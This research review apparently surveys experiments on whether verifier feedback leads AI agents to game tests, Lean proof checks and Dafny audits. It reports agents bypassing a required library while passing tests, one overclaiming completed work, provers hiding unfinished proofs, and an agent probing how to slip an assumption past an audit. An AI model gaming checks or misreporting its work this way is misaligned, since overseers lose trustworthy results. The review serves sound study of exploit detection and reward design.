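The experiment had 18 runs, three with Claude Opus 4.7 and three with GPT-5.5 under each of three conditions. The first condition gave the agent no tests. The second let the agent run the tests freely but described them as a development aid, not the goal. The third removed this warning and some other guidance.

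| Condition | Model | Scores out of 222 | Runs that bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Claude | 165 to 189 | 0 of 3 |
| No tests | GPT-5.5 | 148 to 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Tests with a warning | Claude | 222 in all three | 0 of 3 |
| Tests with a warning | GPT-5.5 | 161, 221 and 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Tests without a warning | Claude | 222 in all three | 2 of 3 |
| Tests without a warning | GPT-5.5 | 221 or 222 | 3 of 3 |

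The score of 161 came from a run in which GPT-5.5 never used the tests and built a real library. The other eleven runs with access to the tests all used them and scored 221 or 222. In seven of those eleven, the demo bypassed the library for at least one of four functions: selection, sorting, resizing or keyboard navigation. Sometimes the library lacked the function, and sometimes the demo used its own copy instead of calling the library's.

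Ma and colleagues confirmed the second kind of bypass by replacing the library's code for a function with code that does nothing and rerunning the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the library's code had not contributed to those passes. The same change in a Claude run that did use its library made 12 of the 29 tests fail. Disabling the twelve library functions that the audit had marked as unused did not change any test results.

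The agents' statements fit this pattern. In one run, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". In another, it delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library, but still listed standalone components among its completed work in its closing message. Claude wrote 10 or 11 files of its own tests in each run without the supplied suite, but none in any run with it.

Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because they associate that term with tests that are misspecified or leak information. A correct library passes all 222 of their tests, the agent can't read the test code, and the instructions never tell it to aim for a high score. They attribute the problem to what a sound test leaves unchecked. These demos still count as exploits under the broader definition, because they pass tests without supplying the library that the task required.

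The zero in the first condition is weaker evidence than it appears because none of those six runs produced a demo. The researchers wrote one for each run and connected it to the agent's library, but an agent's own demo might have bypassed the library in some runs. One of the six libraries had no code for arrow-key navigation, but the researchers' demo supplied the page markup for it, and the audit recorded no problem there.

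Access to the tests also changed how long the agents worked. Claude's runs lasted 17 to 27 minutes without the tests and 65 to 221 minutes with them, and in the longer runs it ran the suite 35 to 114 times. We therefore can't attribute the bypassing to the test names. Ma and colleagues leave less informative feedback, such as the number of passing tests or a single verdict at the end, to future work. An agent told only whether each run of the suite passed might have bypassed the library just as often, since it would still have known that the tests ran on the demo.

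### What newer models do

Newer models also do better on the cases they can see. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on 26 engineering tasks that ranged from speeding up databases to designing an aircraft. Each model attempted every task eight times. Agents had practice cases, but the final score came from hidden cases they could not query. Scores run from 0 for the starting solution to 100 for an estimate of the best attainable result.

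On the 21 tasks where the researchers could score both the practice cases and the hidden cases, finished work scored 18 points higher on the practice cases. For software tasks, the average gap was 20 points, and one attempt in seven passed every practice case but scored zero on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in their longer coding tasks. Every model could pass all the visible tests, but a gap remained on the hidden ones.

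Some of this gap came from special-casing. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which had the largest average gap of any model at 35 points, added database shortcuts that depended on quirks of the practice data. GPT-6.1 Sol was asked to speed up an interpreter, but it made a set of practice programs run faster instead. Honest work can also fail under new conditions, though. In two tasks, the practice data was deliberately taken from different machines or regions, and without those tasks the average gap falls to 12 points.

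The gap averaged 10.6 points when the practice cases resembled the hidden cases, and 20.9 when they came with their answers. This would be consistent with answers making overfitting easier, but the two groups contain different tasks, so the answers may not be the cause.

Cole and colleagues had agents work for another hour on some finished solutions to two of the tasks. They told some of the agents to test every change on the practice cases and keep the original if nothing beat it. These agents resubmitted the original 18% of the time, compared with 3% for agents without the instruction, but their hidden scores were no better. Testing again on the same practice cases can't reveal a fault that those cases don't trigger.

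The researchers found attempts at deliberate cheating in only 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%). Only eight attempts earned a reward, and tampering never raised a score because the grader ran separately with its own copy of the checking code. The low rate is weak evidence of how these models would behave if they could reach the grader.

The results of *CheatBench* (2026) are less reassuring. It plants clues that can lead an agent to a reference answer and records whether the agent finds them and cheats. The older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer clues than the newer GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and acted on fewer of those they found. The comparison used only 11 to 20 examples of each task, and the tasks included locating photographs and creative writing, so the results may not apply to coding agents. Models of the same generation also differed widely, with GPT-5 cheating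 on 95% of the photograph examples and Gemini 2.5 Pro on none.

### Pass/fail against detailed replies

The only experiment here that compared one-bit replies with detailed ones didn't measure exploits. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) had agents write control software for a simulated microcontroller. In the easiest of the five tasks, the software keeps a tank's water level between two limits and switches the pump off if the sensor fails. The researchers tested seven models, three times on each task, at four levels of feedback. The results below are totals across all models.

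| Feedback | Submissions | Runs that passed, out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no tools for testing | One | 37 |
| Only the agent's own tests | One | 39 |
| Pass or fail from the hidden tests | Repeated | 48 |
| Details of the hidden failure | Repeated | 56 |

The first two levels allow one submission and the last two allow as many as fit into an hour, so the rise from 39 to 48 could come from the feedback, the extra attempts, or both. The last two levels differ only in whether the replies include details or just say pass or fail. Adding the details brought eight more passes, few enough to be chance. The gain was largest for some of the weaker models. Qwen3.5-9B went from 3 passes out of 15 to 7, while GPT-5.4 went from 15 to 14. García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that with 15 runs per model, they could reliably detect only differences of roughly 45 to 50 percentage points or more.

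The hidden tests that produced the replies also decided success, so a program that special-cased a reported failure would count as a pass. It would be fairly easy to check for this by running the simulated tanks and heaters in new scenarios. Any program that passed the original tests but broke the written requirements in a new scenario would be an exploit. Comparing the share of such programs in the last two rows would give the missing measurement, because those rows have the same rule on submissions and differ only in how detailed the replies are.

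The table below lists what changed within each experiment. "Same" means that the researchers held a factor fixed.

| Experiment | Attempts | Detail of replies | Test access | Prompt | Measured exploits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, submissions | One or up to ten | More reports with more attempts | Same | Same | Yes |
| Zhong and colleagues, access | Same | Less to read when tests are hidden | Full, read-only or hidden | Same | Yes |
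| Zhong and colleagues, wording | Same | Same | Same | Four versions | Yes |
| Zhong and colleagues, flagging | Fewer if the agent flags the task | Same | Same | Added an option to stop | Yes |
| Gabor and colleagues | Up to the agent | One failure, or up to three in the shared framework | Same | Not compared | Yes |
| METR | Not controlled | Not controlled | Scoring code visible on RE-Bench | Varied separately on one task | Yes |
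| Ma and colleagues | Up to the agent, with far more work when it had tests | None, or test names with pass/fail | None, or runnable with hidden source | Three versions | Yes, by auditing the library |
| Cole and colleagues, extra hour | Same | Same | Same | With or without an instruction to check changes | No, only hidden scores |
| García-Carrasco and colleagues | One or repeated | Four levels | Hidden tests throughout | Not compared | No, only success |

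## Do proof errors help models exploit the proof checker or the theorem statement?

A formal proof covers every possible input, so a model can't pass by handling only the tested cases. But a model can still exploit any flaws in the software around the proof checker, or a theorem that doesn't mean what its author intended, and it may be able to rewrite the statement it has to prove. Detailed feedback has helped models prove more theorems and verify more programs, but no published experiment seems to have compared how often models use these exploits with and without that feedback. The closest evidence comes from an audit of a Lean prover that used exploits without ever reading an error message, and from a Dafny experiment that penalised exploits during training.

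### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant for stating theorems and writing proofs that a computer can check. This theorem states that every year divisible by 400 is also divisible by 4.

```lean
theorem div_by_four (y : Nat) (h : y % 400 = 0) : y % 4 = 0 := by
  omega
```

The first line is the statement, which contains an assumption named `h` and a goal, `y % 4 = 0`. The proof comes after `by` and consists of commands called tactics. Each tactic either finishes the current goal or replaces it with simpler ones. This proof needs only `omega`, a tactic that solves many problems about whole numbers.

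Suppose a model writes `exact h` instead, which uses the assumption `h` as the proof of the goal. Lean reports a type mismatch, because `h` proves `y % 400 = 0` and the goal is `y % 4 = 0`. The message includes the line number and both statements, which is much more information than "fail" alone.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) describes the two stages in which Lean works. Lean first elaborates each tactic, working out the full logical steps behind it, and records any errors. A small program called the kernel then checks the finished proof against the rules of the logic. The kernel doesn't rely on the tactics being correct, so a bug in a tactic such as `omega` shouldn't lead Lean to accept a false theorem.

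Lean also lets people leave proofs unfinished. A file whose proof is just the word `sorry` compiles with a warning. `sorry` uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove any statement. The kernel accepts the result because the logic permits axioms, but the command `#print axioms div_by_four` lists every axiom the theorem depends on. A finished proof may depend on a few standard axioms, but not on `sorryAx`.

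An evaluation script therefore can't accept a file as a proof just because it compiles. Many scripts also search for `sorry` and reject any file that contains it. An error in this search can make the verdict wrong even if the kernel is sound.

### An unfinished proof that passed

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an open model trained to write Lean proofs, got past such a search. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) recounts the case from the model's technical report. The model used `apply?`, a tactic that looks through Lean's library for a theorem that fits the goal. If `apply?` can't complete the proof, it should leave an explicit placeholder. In Lean 4.9.0 it sometimes didn't, and the model exploited this in proofs that also used certain theorems about the sizes of sets. These proofs compiled, the script found no `sorry` in them, and the problems counted as solved.

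This was a checker flaw in the software around the kernel. An axiom report would have exposed it, because the supposed proofs still depended on `sorryAx`.

Kim and Yun list DeepSeek-Prover-V2 among the systems whose training used Lean to verify whole proofs. If the model was rewarded only for whether Lean accepted the proof, it learned the exploit from pass-or-fail feedback, as the models in the train puzzles did.

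In August 2026, Vamshi and Yang audited the same model on 659 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of formalised university competition problems. They used Lean 4.15.0, a newer version in which the exploit still worked. They ran `#print axioms` on every proof that compiled and removed those that depended on `sorryAx`.

They compared two ways of using the model. In plain sampling, it wrote 32 or 128 independent proofs per problem. The other method was a tree search over proof plans in ordinary language, which repeated these steps four times:

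1. Choose a plan to extend. The search favours plans with a high average score $Q$ and plans that it has rarely tried, using the formula below.
2. Ask the model for four possible next steps.
3. For each step, have the model write several complete proofs and check them with Lean. A critic model also rates the step.
4. Add the critic's rating to the share of proofs that compiled, and use this score to update every plan that led to the step.

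$$\text{priority} = Q + \sqrt{2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of times the search has visited the plan, and $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of times it has visited the plan that this one extends. With two proofs per step, the total is 32 attempts, the same as for plain sampling. The model that wrote the proofs never received Lean's error messages. Lean's verdicts affected only which plans the model worked on next.

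| Method | Attempts per problem | Apparent solutions | Solutions with a hidden placeholder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 41% |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 43% |

Tree search produced more than twice as many exploits as plain sampling at both budgets. It also found more real proofs, 16 against 9 with 32 attempts and 25 against 10 with 128. Compared with plain sampling, the share of solutions that were exploits was ten percentage points higher with 32 attempts and one point lower with 128. One exploit more or less among the 13 solutions would change that share by about eight points, and each row comes from a single run, so these results don't clearly show that tree search increases the share of exploits.

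The search could in principle have helped the model exploit the proof checker. The audit ran only after the search, so a proof with a hidden placeholder raised a plan's score as much as a real one. Vamshi and Yang don't blame the search for the exploits, but they suggest that it may increase the number of successful exploits by a model that already produces them. Two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, produced no proofs that depended on `sorryAx` in any of the tests.

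These results show that a model doesn't need error messages to use this exploit. It is still unknown whether error messages would make the exploit more common. Prover Agent, the only method in the study that showed Lean's errors to the prover, ran on MiniF2F, a set of easier competition problems. The audit found no successful exploits by any method on that set. With the DeepSeek model, Prover Agent solved 81.7% of the problems in 260 attempts, compared with 82.6% for the tree search and 78.2% for plain sampling, each with 256 attempts.

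Ordinary Lean errors would probably make little difference to this exploit, because they describe the goal and the step that failed, not the script that searches for `sorry`. A message such as "rejected because the file contains sorry" would be more useful to a model looking for a way around the search. To test this, one could run the same model on PutnamBench separately with bare verdicts, Lean errors and messages from the script, then compare the axiom reports.

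### Training on Lean's errors

Lean's error messages can also provide a finer training signal. Kim and Yun used them to give each tactic its own reward. In a proof that passes, every tactic gets 1. In a proof that fails, tactics before the first error get −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later ones get −0.1. They then subtract the share of the group's proofs that passed from each reward and add the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token, which usually determines the tactic.

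Suppose a quarter of the proofs in a group pass. Each tactic in a passing proof gets +0.75. In a failed proof with three tactics, where the second contains the first error, the additions are −0.30, −0.35 and −0.35. Valid steps in a failed proof therefore lose slightly less than the other steps, but the proof never gains from them, unlike a program that prints "0" and earns partial credit for running.

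The gains were small. STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter model, initially solved 56.7% of MiniF2F within 64 attempts. Training on the final verdict raised this by 1.2 points, and adding the rewards for individual tactics raised it by 2.5. Neither reward improved the 64-attempt result on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems. A second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, followed a similar pattern, with differences of less than a point on both benchmarks.

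These figures are pass rates, with no accompanying axiom report. If `apply?` left a hidden placeholder in a proof that passed, this method would give extra credit to that specific tactic, which would reinforce the exploit more precisely than a coarser reward would.

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) kept a simple success-or-failure reward and put the error messages in the model's context instead. During training, the model wrote a proof, read Lean's output if it failed, and tried again. The paper compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same reward and training algorithm. The table shows the share of MiniF2F problems solved with 32 samples.

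| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with error messages | First proof only, after training with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B | 63.1% | 65.5% | 68.4% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.6% | 75.6% | 76.6% | 75.4% |

When only the first proof in each sample counts (last column), the models trained with error messages did no better than those trained without them. Their advantage came from getting another try after receiving the errors. Song and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained with critiques.

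Ji and colleagues tested on Lean 4.9.0, the version with the documented `apply?` flaw, and one of their two starting models was the DeepSeek model that exploited it. They counted proofs that compile, so their results don't show whether training made the exploit more or less common. The MiniF2F scores are probably sound, since the later audit found no successful exploits by this model on that benchmark. Exploits on the training problems are a greater concern, because any proof with a hidden placeholder that passed the checker would have earned the full reward.

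They also tried to build a finer reward from Lean's errors, without success. Kim and Yun's small gains from a similar idea may therefore depend on how they assigned the rewards. In Kim and Yun's tests, performance fell when they stopped treating every tactic after the first error as failed.

A third approach uses no rewards. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) made about 260,000 altered versions of 39,492 correct proofs by swapping in a similar theorem or tactic, or by having a language model rewrite part of the proof. They kept the versions that failed to compile and trained models to recover the original proof from the broken one and Lean's error message. After training, a model with 4 billion parameters repaired 27.4% of unseen broken proofs, up from 1.1% and slightly more than a specialised prover eight times its size.

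This method gives a model little reason to learn exploits, because it trains the model to imitate known proofs instead of rewarding any proof that compiles. An exploit could enter the training data only through the original proofs. However, Wang and colleagues also count a repair as successful if it compiles, so it would be useful to report which axioms the repaired proofs use.

### A reward for each proof obligation

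Dafny gives more structured feedback than Lean. A Dafny method has preconditions, which callers must meet, and postconditions, which the method guarantees when it finishes. The verifier usually also needs loop invariants, which are facts that hold on every pass through a loop. The verifier turns all of these into separate proof obligations and reports which ones it can't prove.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used these reports as a training reward. Its agents had up to 20 turns to write a program, run it, read the verifier's errors and submit. There were two kinds of task. In code generation, the agent received a specification and wrote both the program and the annotations needed for its proof. In proof repair, it received a correct program and only had to supply the annotations.

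The reward begins with the share of obligations proved, which they calculate separately for postconditions, preconditions, safety (such as array bounds), loop invariants and termination. If a task has $N_c$ obligations in category $c$ and the verifier reports $e_c$ failures, then

$$r_c = \frac{\max(0, N_c - e_c)}{N_c}, \qquad \Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c r_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

where the sums include only categories that the task uses. In code generation, the weight $w_c$ is 1 for postconditions, 0.5 for preconditions and safety, and 0.25 for invariants and termination. In proof repair, invariants get the weight of 1, because finding them is the main difficulty.

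The counts $N_c$ are fixed before the agent starts, so it can't raise its score by adding easy obligations. If the counts could change, an agent that had proved one of two obligations could add eight invariants that are just `true` and have proved nine out of ten.

An integrity audit checks every submission in two ways. The first compares the specification with the original and rejects any change in meaning, such as a weaker postcondition. The second looks for constructs that make Dafny accept a claim without proof, such as `assume`, which plays a similar role to `sorry`. The final score is

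$$s = \Omega - 1 \cdot [\text{specification changed}] - 3 \cdot [\text{proof bypassed}] + 2 \cdot [\text{verified honestly}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a code generation task has two postconditions and two safety checks, and the agent can prove all of them except the second postcondition. The table compares the agent's options with those under a binary reward, which is 1 for an honest verified program and 0 for anything else. Ma and colleagues also tested this binary reward.

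| Submission | $\Omega$ | Detailed reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proves everything | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Leaves the second postcondition unproved | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Weakens the second postcondition until it passes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Assumes the second postcondition | 1 | −2 | 0 |

An agent that never submits gets −1.5. Without this penalty, agents became more likely to submit nothing early in training, when most attempts scored near zero. Submitting a proof that assumes the result scores even lower than not submitting, so an agent that can't find a proof has no reason to fake one.

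### Hidden checks on the proof

The reward for proof repair includes another safeguard. A specification defines a program's result but not the intermediate facts needed to prove that result. Ma and colleagues took those facts from a reference proof and used them as probes that the agent never sees. They insert each fact at the right point in the agent's submission and use Dafny to check whether the agent's own annotations are enough to prove it.

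The way the program inserts the probes affects how many pass. If it added a reference fact as another loop invariant, Dafny could assume the fact at the start of each iteration while proving that it still held at the end, so the fact would be used in its own proof. In Ma and colleagues' test of deliberately useless annotations, most of the probes passed when added as invariants. Inserting them as separate assertions cut the pass rate to about a third of that.

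They also dropped any fact that Dafny could prove without help, which removed about two thirds of the reference annotations. Most proof repair tasks in DafnyBench, their main set of Dafny programs, were left with no probes. The hidden probes therefore affected mainly the harder tasks, and code generation didn't use them.

Even with these precautions, partial credit could favour the wrong program. In one logged code generation task, the agent had to find two numbers in an unsorted array that add up to a target. It first submitted a method that works only on sorted arrays and got the maximum partial credit of 1. It later submitted a correct method without the necessary invariants and got 0.67.

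The incorrect program included the invariant that one position always stays below another, although the loop ends only when this stops being true. Dafny reported the invariant as unproved but, as it normally does, still assumed it when checking the rest. The invariant contradicts the loop's exit condition, and any postcondition follows from a contradiction. The failed invariants did not lower the score because the fixed counts covered only the specification. This explanation is inferred from the log, but the scores are clear. Dafny rejected the program, so this wasn't an exploit, but it resembles rewarding a constant answer for running without errors.

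### Does the detailed reward work better?

Ma and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with each reward, keeping the environment, the number of training steps and the other settings the same. The agents could read Dafny's errors in both cases, so the experiment compares the rewards rather than access to error messages. The figures below give the share of unseen DafnyBench tasks in which the final program passed both the verifier and the audit.

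| Training | Code generation | Proof repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 67.4% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 53.2% | 60.9% |
| Binary reward | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Detailed reward | 93.5% | 76.7% |

On code generation, the model trained with the detailed reward solved about 28 more of the 124 tasks than the model trained with the binary reward. On proof repair, the difference was only two tasks out of 129, which could easily be chance. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference on code generation to groups in which every attempt fails, where a binary reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from.

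Some of the advantage could have other causes. In code generation, a second model that specialised in proofs helped complete the agent's annotations, and each run used a specialist trained with that run's reward. Ma and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint on the same tasks they reported results for, which tends to inflate scores, although they did this for both rewards. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the 22.5-point advantage. Without any specialist, the agent trained with the detailed reward still scored 88.7%.

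The experiment provides more limited evidence about exploits because the two rewards differ in their penalties as well as their detail. The binary reward gives 0 to both a fake proof and an honest failure, so training doesn't favor the honest failure. The detailed reward gives the fake proof −2 or less. If exploits became rarer, this penalty could explain the drop even if the partial credit had no effect.

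Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. With the detailed reward, this fell to near zero for the largest model. Some of these failures were harmless edits, such as rewriting a `for` loop as a `while` loop, which the audit also rejects in proof repair. Ma and colleagues give no comparable figures for the binary run. The comparison shows that a detailed reward can help a great deal when exploits are penalized, but not what the same reward would do without the audit.

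Without the audit, the detailed reward would probably encourage exploits. In the example above, weakening or assuming the postcondition would raise the score from 0.67 to 3. An unaudited binary reward would encourage the same exploits, but only once they made the whole program pass, while the detailed reward would also give credit for each obligation removed along the way. A direct test would be to train agents on each reward, with and without the penalties, and run the audit separately on every submission.

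### What an agent does with the audit's messages

The audit also gives detailed feedback, since it identifies the clause or construct it rejected. Two logged episodes show how an agent can use this information honestly or look for a way around the check.

In the first, the agent had to add annotations to a program that removes odd numbers from an array. After an early rejection and a partial proof, it submitted a nearly empty file. Dafny reported success because there was nothing left to prove, but the audit listed the missing lines and the score was −0.6. The agent then restored the original program, added suitable invariants and passed both checks.

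The second episode involved an impossible task. The specification required a method to find a whole number whose square lies strictly between two given values, even when no such number exists, as with 4 and 8. The agent worked this out, noted in a comment that the method couldn't meet its specification, and wrote `assume false`. Dafny accepted the program because anything follows from a false assumption, but the audit flagged `assume false` and the score was −3.

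On its next turn, the agent considered whether only `assume false` was forbidden and another form of `assume` might be allowed. It drafted `assume x < z*z < y`, which assumes the required result, but reached its length limit before submitting anything. The second check also covers unproved assumptions other than `assume false`, so it would probably have rejected this one.

This is the clearest example of detailed feedback leading a model towards another exploit, though it is a single episode from early in training. The message about `assume false` gave the agent information about the checker, not the program. An agent told only "fail" would have had less reason to try a different wording. But the task also gave the agent no honest way to pass and no option to report the error, much like the impossible tests of Zhong and colleagues.

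### Theorems that don't mean what their author intended

No proof checker can detect that an author has formalised the wrong statement. Suppose someone wants to prove a fact about century years that aren't leap years, but writes the assumptions as `y % 100 = 0` and `y % 4 = 1`. Every multiple of 100 is a multiple of 4, so no year satisfies both assumptions. The tactic `omega` can find this contradiction and use it to prove any goal. The proof is valid, so the axiom report is clean even though the statement is wrong.

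Experts make errors like this too. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis that found 10% of the expert-written specifications in the DafnySynthesis benchmark to be wrong, and its own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%. We can't tell from these figures how many of the flaws would let an incorrect program pass, since some would instead reject correct ones.

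A proof can also be about the wrong object. On SWE-Proof, a benchmark based on real software issues, Ma and colleagues had agents write a patch for the software and a separate Python model of the required behaviour with a formal proof. At their best, the trained agents verified 88.1% of the Python models, but only 72.5% of the patches passed the project's hidden tests. The proofs covered the Python models, so they couldn't guarantee that the patches worked.

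A model proving a theorem is given the full statement, including any contradictory assumptions, before its first attempt, so error messages reveal less about a faulty theorem than about a faulty hidden test. Detailed errors could still help the model find a conflict between the assumptions or an easy proof of a wrong statement, but any increase in exploits should be smaller than with hidden tests. No experiment seems to have measured this increase.

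### When the model writes the specification

The risk is greater if a model can write or change the specification. If Dafny reports that it can't prove the second postcondition, the easiest response is to delete it. A message that only says "fail" doesn't identify which postcondition to remove. The model could delete them all, but a reviewer would notice an empty specification more easily than one missing clause.

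A weak specification can pass the verifier without any deception. A postcondition of `ensures true` holds for every program, so the verifier always accepts it. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious example, in which a method returns the largest number in an array, but its specification requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. A method that returned 100 for the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] would also meet this requirement.

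Their training method rewards a model for writing a precise specification of a finished program. It first runs the program to obtain correct outputs, then has a language model propose wrong ones. For the array above, the correct output is 5, and the wrong ones are 14, 100 and 3. For an empty array, the correct output is −1, and a wrong one is 99. Once a specification passes Dafny, its reward depends on the share of wrong outputs it rules out.

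The weak specification applies only to arrays with at least one element, so it rules out only the output 3 and scores 0.25. A stronger one also requires the result to be in the array, which rules out 14 and 100 and raises the score to 0.75, but it still doesn't cover the empty array. A specification of `ensures true` would pass Dafny but rule out no outputs, so the extra detail in this reward helps close a gap.

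On a benchmark unlike the training data, a model with 7 billion parameters had a successful verification rate about 50% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained only to imitate examples. Its score for ruling out wrong outputs was about 26% higher, also in relative terms. That score depends on which wrong outputs the language model included, so a specification could rule out all of them and still be incomplete.

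Zeng and colleagues use a stricter check that doesn't depend on examples. Dafny must prove that every output the specification allows equals the program's actual output. For a method that returns the larger of two numbers, a specification that only requires the result to be at least as large as the first number fails this check, because it allows many other outputs.

They also found that it is difficult to write complete specifications that pass the verifier. When Claude Sonnet 4 turned LeetCode programming problems into detailed specifications, only about 7% were complete and passed. To build a benchmark of verified programs, they had to add a weaker, incomplete specification for each problem. Selecting for specifications that pass the verifier can therefore select for weaker ones, even when nobody is trying to exploit it.

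Both methods compare the specification with the program, not with the intended task. Suppose a model writes the leap-year function as `year % 4 == 0` and a specification stating that the result is true exactly when the year is divisible by 4. The specification rules out every output the program can't produce, and Dafny can prove the two equivalent, but both wrongly count 1900 as a leap year. To catch such errors, Zeng and colleagues propose translating the specification back into ordinary language so the user can check whether it describes what they wanted.

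## Do planners and rule learners generalise from counterexamples or memorise them?

A formal proof has to hold for every input, but a plan has to work only once, from one starting point. A model that uses detailed feedback to fix a plan therefore gains little by memorising. If the validator's rules match the real world, a plan that passes is correct. Memorising becomes a problem when the output has to work on new cases, as with a program that guides a planner or a rule for sorting records. Counterexamples led to general solutions in some of these experiments and to lists of exceptions in others. The outcome seems to depend on how many cases the verifier checks and how capable the model is.

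### Checking a plan with three blocks

In Blocksworld, a standard exercise in planning research, a robot arm moves blocks one at a time. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands alone on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

A planning task consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is a set of facts, such as "C is on A" and "the hand is empty". Each action $a$ has preconditions, which must hold before the arm can perform it, and effects, which add some facts and delete others. If the preconditions hold in state $s$, the action leads to the state

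$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

Researchers usually write these tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file, the domain, contains the actions, and another contains the objects, the initial state and the goal. Picking up a block from the table looks like this:

```lisp
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b - block)
  :precondition (and (on-table ?b) (clear ?b) (hand-empty))
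  :effect (and (holding ?b)
               (not (hand-empty)) (not (clear ?b)) (not (on-table ?b))))
```

Here `clear` means that nothing is on top of the block. VAL, a widely used plan validator, simulates a plan with these rules. It checks the preconditions of each action, updates the state, and finally checks the goal. Suppose a model proposes this plan:

1. Pick up A.
2. Stack A on B.
3. Pick up B.
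4. Stack B on C.

Step 1 fails because C is on top of A. Step 3 has a similar fault because A would be on top of B by then. The reply can include some or all of this.

| Level | Reply |
|---|---|
| No feedback | None |
| Binary | The plan is invalid |
| First error | Step 1 cannot run because A is not clear |
| All errors | Step 1 cannot run because A is not clear, and step 3 cannot run because B is not clear |

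A correct plan moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The first error shows that the model needs to move C, and the full list also suggests that its tower is in the wrong order.

### GPT-4 at four levels of feedback

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) compared these four levels on random Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 had one attempt without feedback and up to 15 with it.

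| Feedback | Problems solved | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 100 (40%) | 1.00 |
| Binary | 37 of 50 (74%) | 5.38 |
| First error | 43 of 50 (86%) | 4.18 |
| All errors | 43 of 50 (86%) | 4.42 |

The rise from 40% to 74% combines the effect of the verdict with that of the extra attempts. The last three rows are a fairer comparison because they share the same limit. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that detail made little difference, but with 50 problems per level, the 12-point difference between binary and detailed feedback has a standard error of

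$$\sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{50} + \frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{50}} \approx 0.08$$

or about 8 points. The 95% interval runs from about −3.5 to 27.5 points, so the data fit both their conclusion and a large benefit. In the paper's main experiment, first-error feedback solved 88 of 100 problems. That is 14 points above the binary result, with a standard error of about 7, which makes some benefit more likely. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

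### Training on the validator's reply

*Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025) later used VAL's feedback for training. Models wrote out every state and action in a plan, VAL checked each step, and the models trained on the results for up to 15 rounds. Binary feedback indicated whether each action was valid, while detailed feedback also listed the failed preconditions or incorrect effects. The models received no feedback during the final test, which had 100 problems in each domain.

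| Test domain | Llama-3-8B, binary | Llama-3-8B, detailed | GPT-4, binary | GPT-4, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 89% | 94% | 84% | 91% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 49% | 64% | 44% | 59% |
| Logistics | 72% | 79% | 69% | 78% |

Detailed feedback did better in all six comparisons, and again in all six with a ten-round limit. Several of the individual differences could be noise, but the pattern is fairly convincing. The largest gains came in Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules as Blocksworld but gives the facts and actions misleading names. A model can't guess from these names what an action requires, so an explanation of the failure may help more.

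The binary feedback in this experiment already identified which actions were invalid, not just whether the whole plan passed. The comparison therefore measures the value of adding the reason an action failed, and provides little evidence about the value of locating the errors.

These accuracies also don't separate planning domains the models had trained on from new ones. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on problems from ten domains, with a correct plan for each. They also took a version that had trained once on these plans, in a compact notation, and trained it further with a reward from VAL. They tested the models on 1,000 new problems from the same ten domains and 500 from two other domains.

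| Training | Familiar domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| Example plans, standard notation | 82.9% | 0% |
| Example plans, compact notation | 72.2% | 0% |
| Example plans, all names replaced by arbitrary symbols | 71.4% | 0% |
| Compact notation, then VAL reward | 78.1% | 0% |

The VAL reward helped in familiar domains, at least compared with more training on example plans in the same notation. In Blocksworld, it raised the share of valid plans from 4% to 92%. But it did not help in new domains. Replacing the names with arbitrary symbols cut the results in the Maintenance domain from 98% to zero, although the problems kept the same structure. The models had apparently learned patterns tied to particular names and domains. However, the symbols also changed from one problem to the next, so part of the drop may come from the inconsistent naming.

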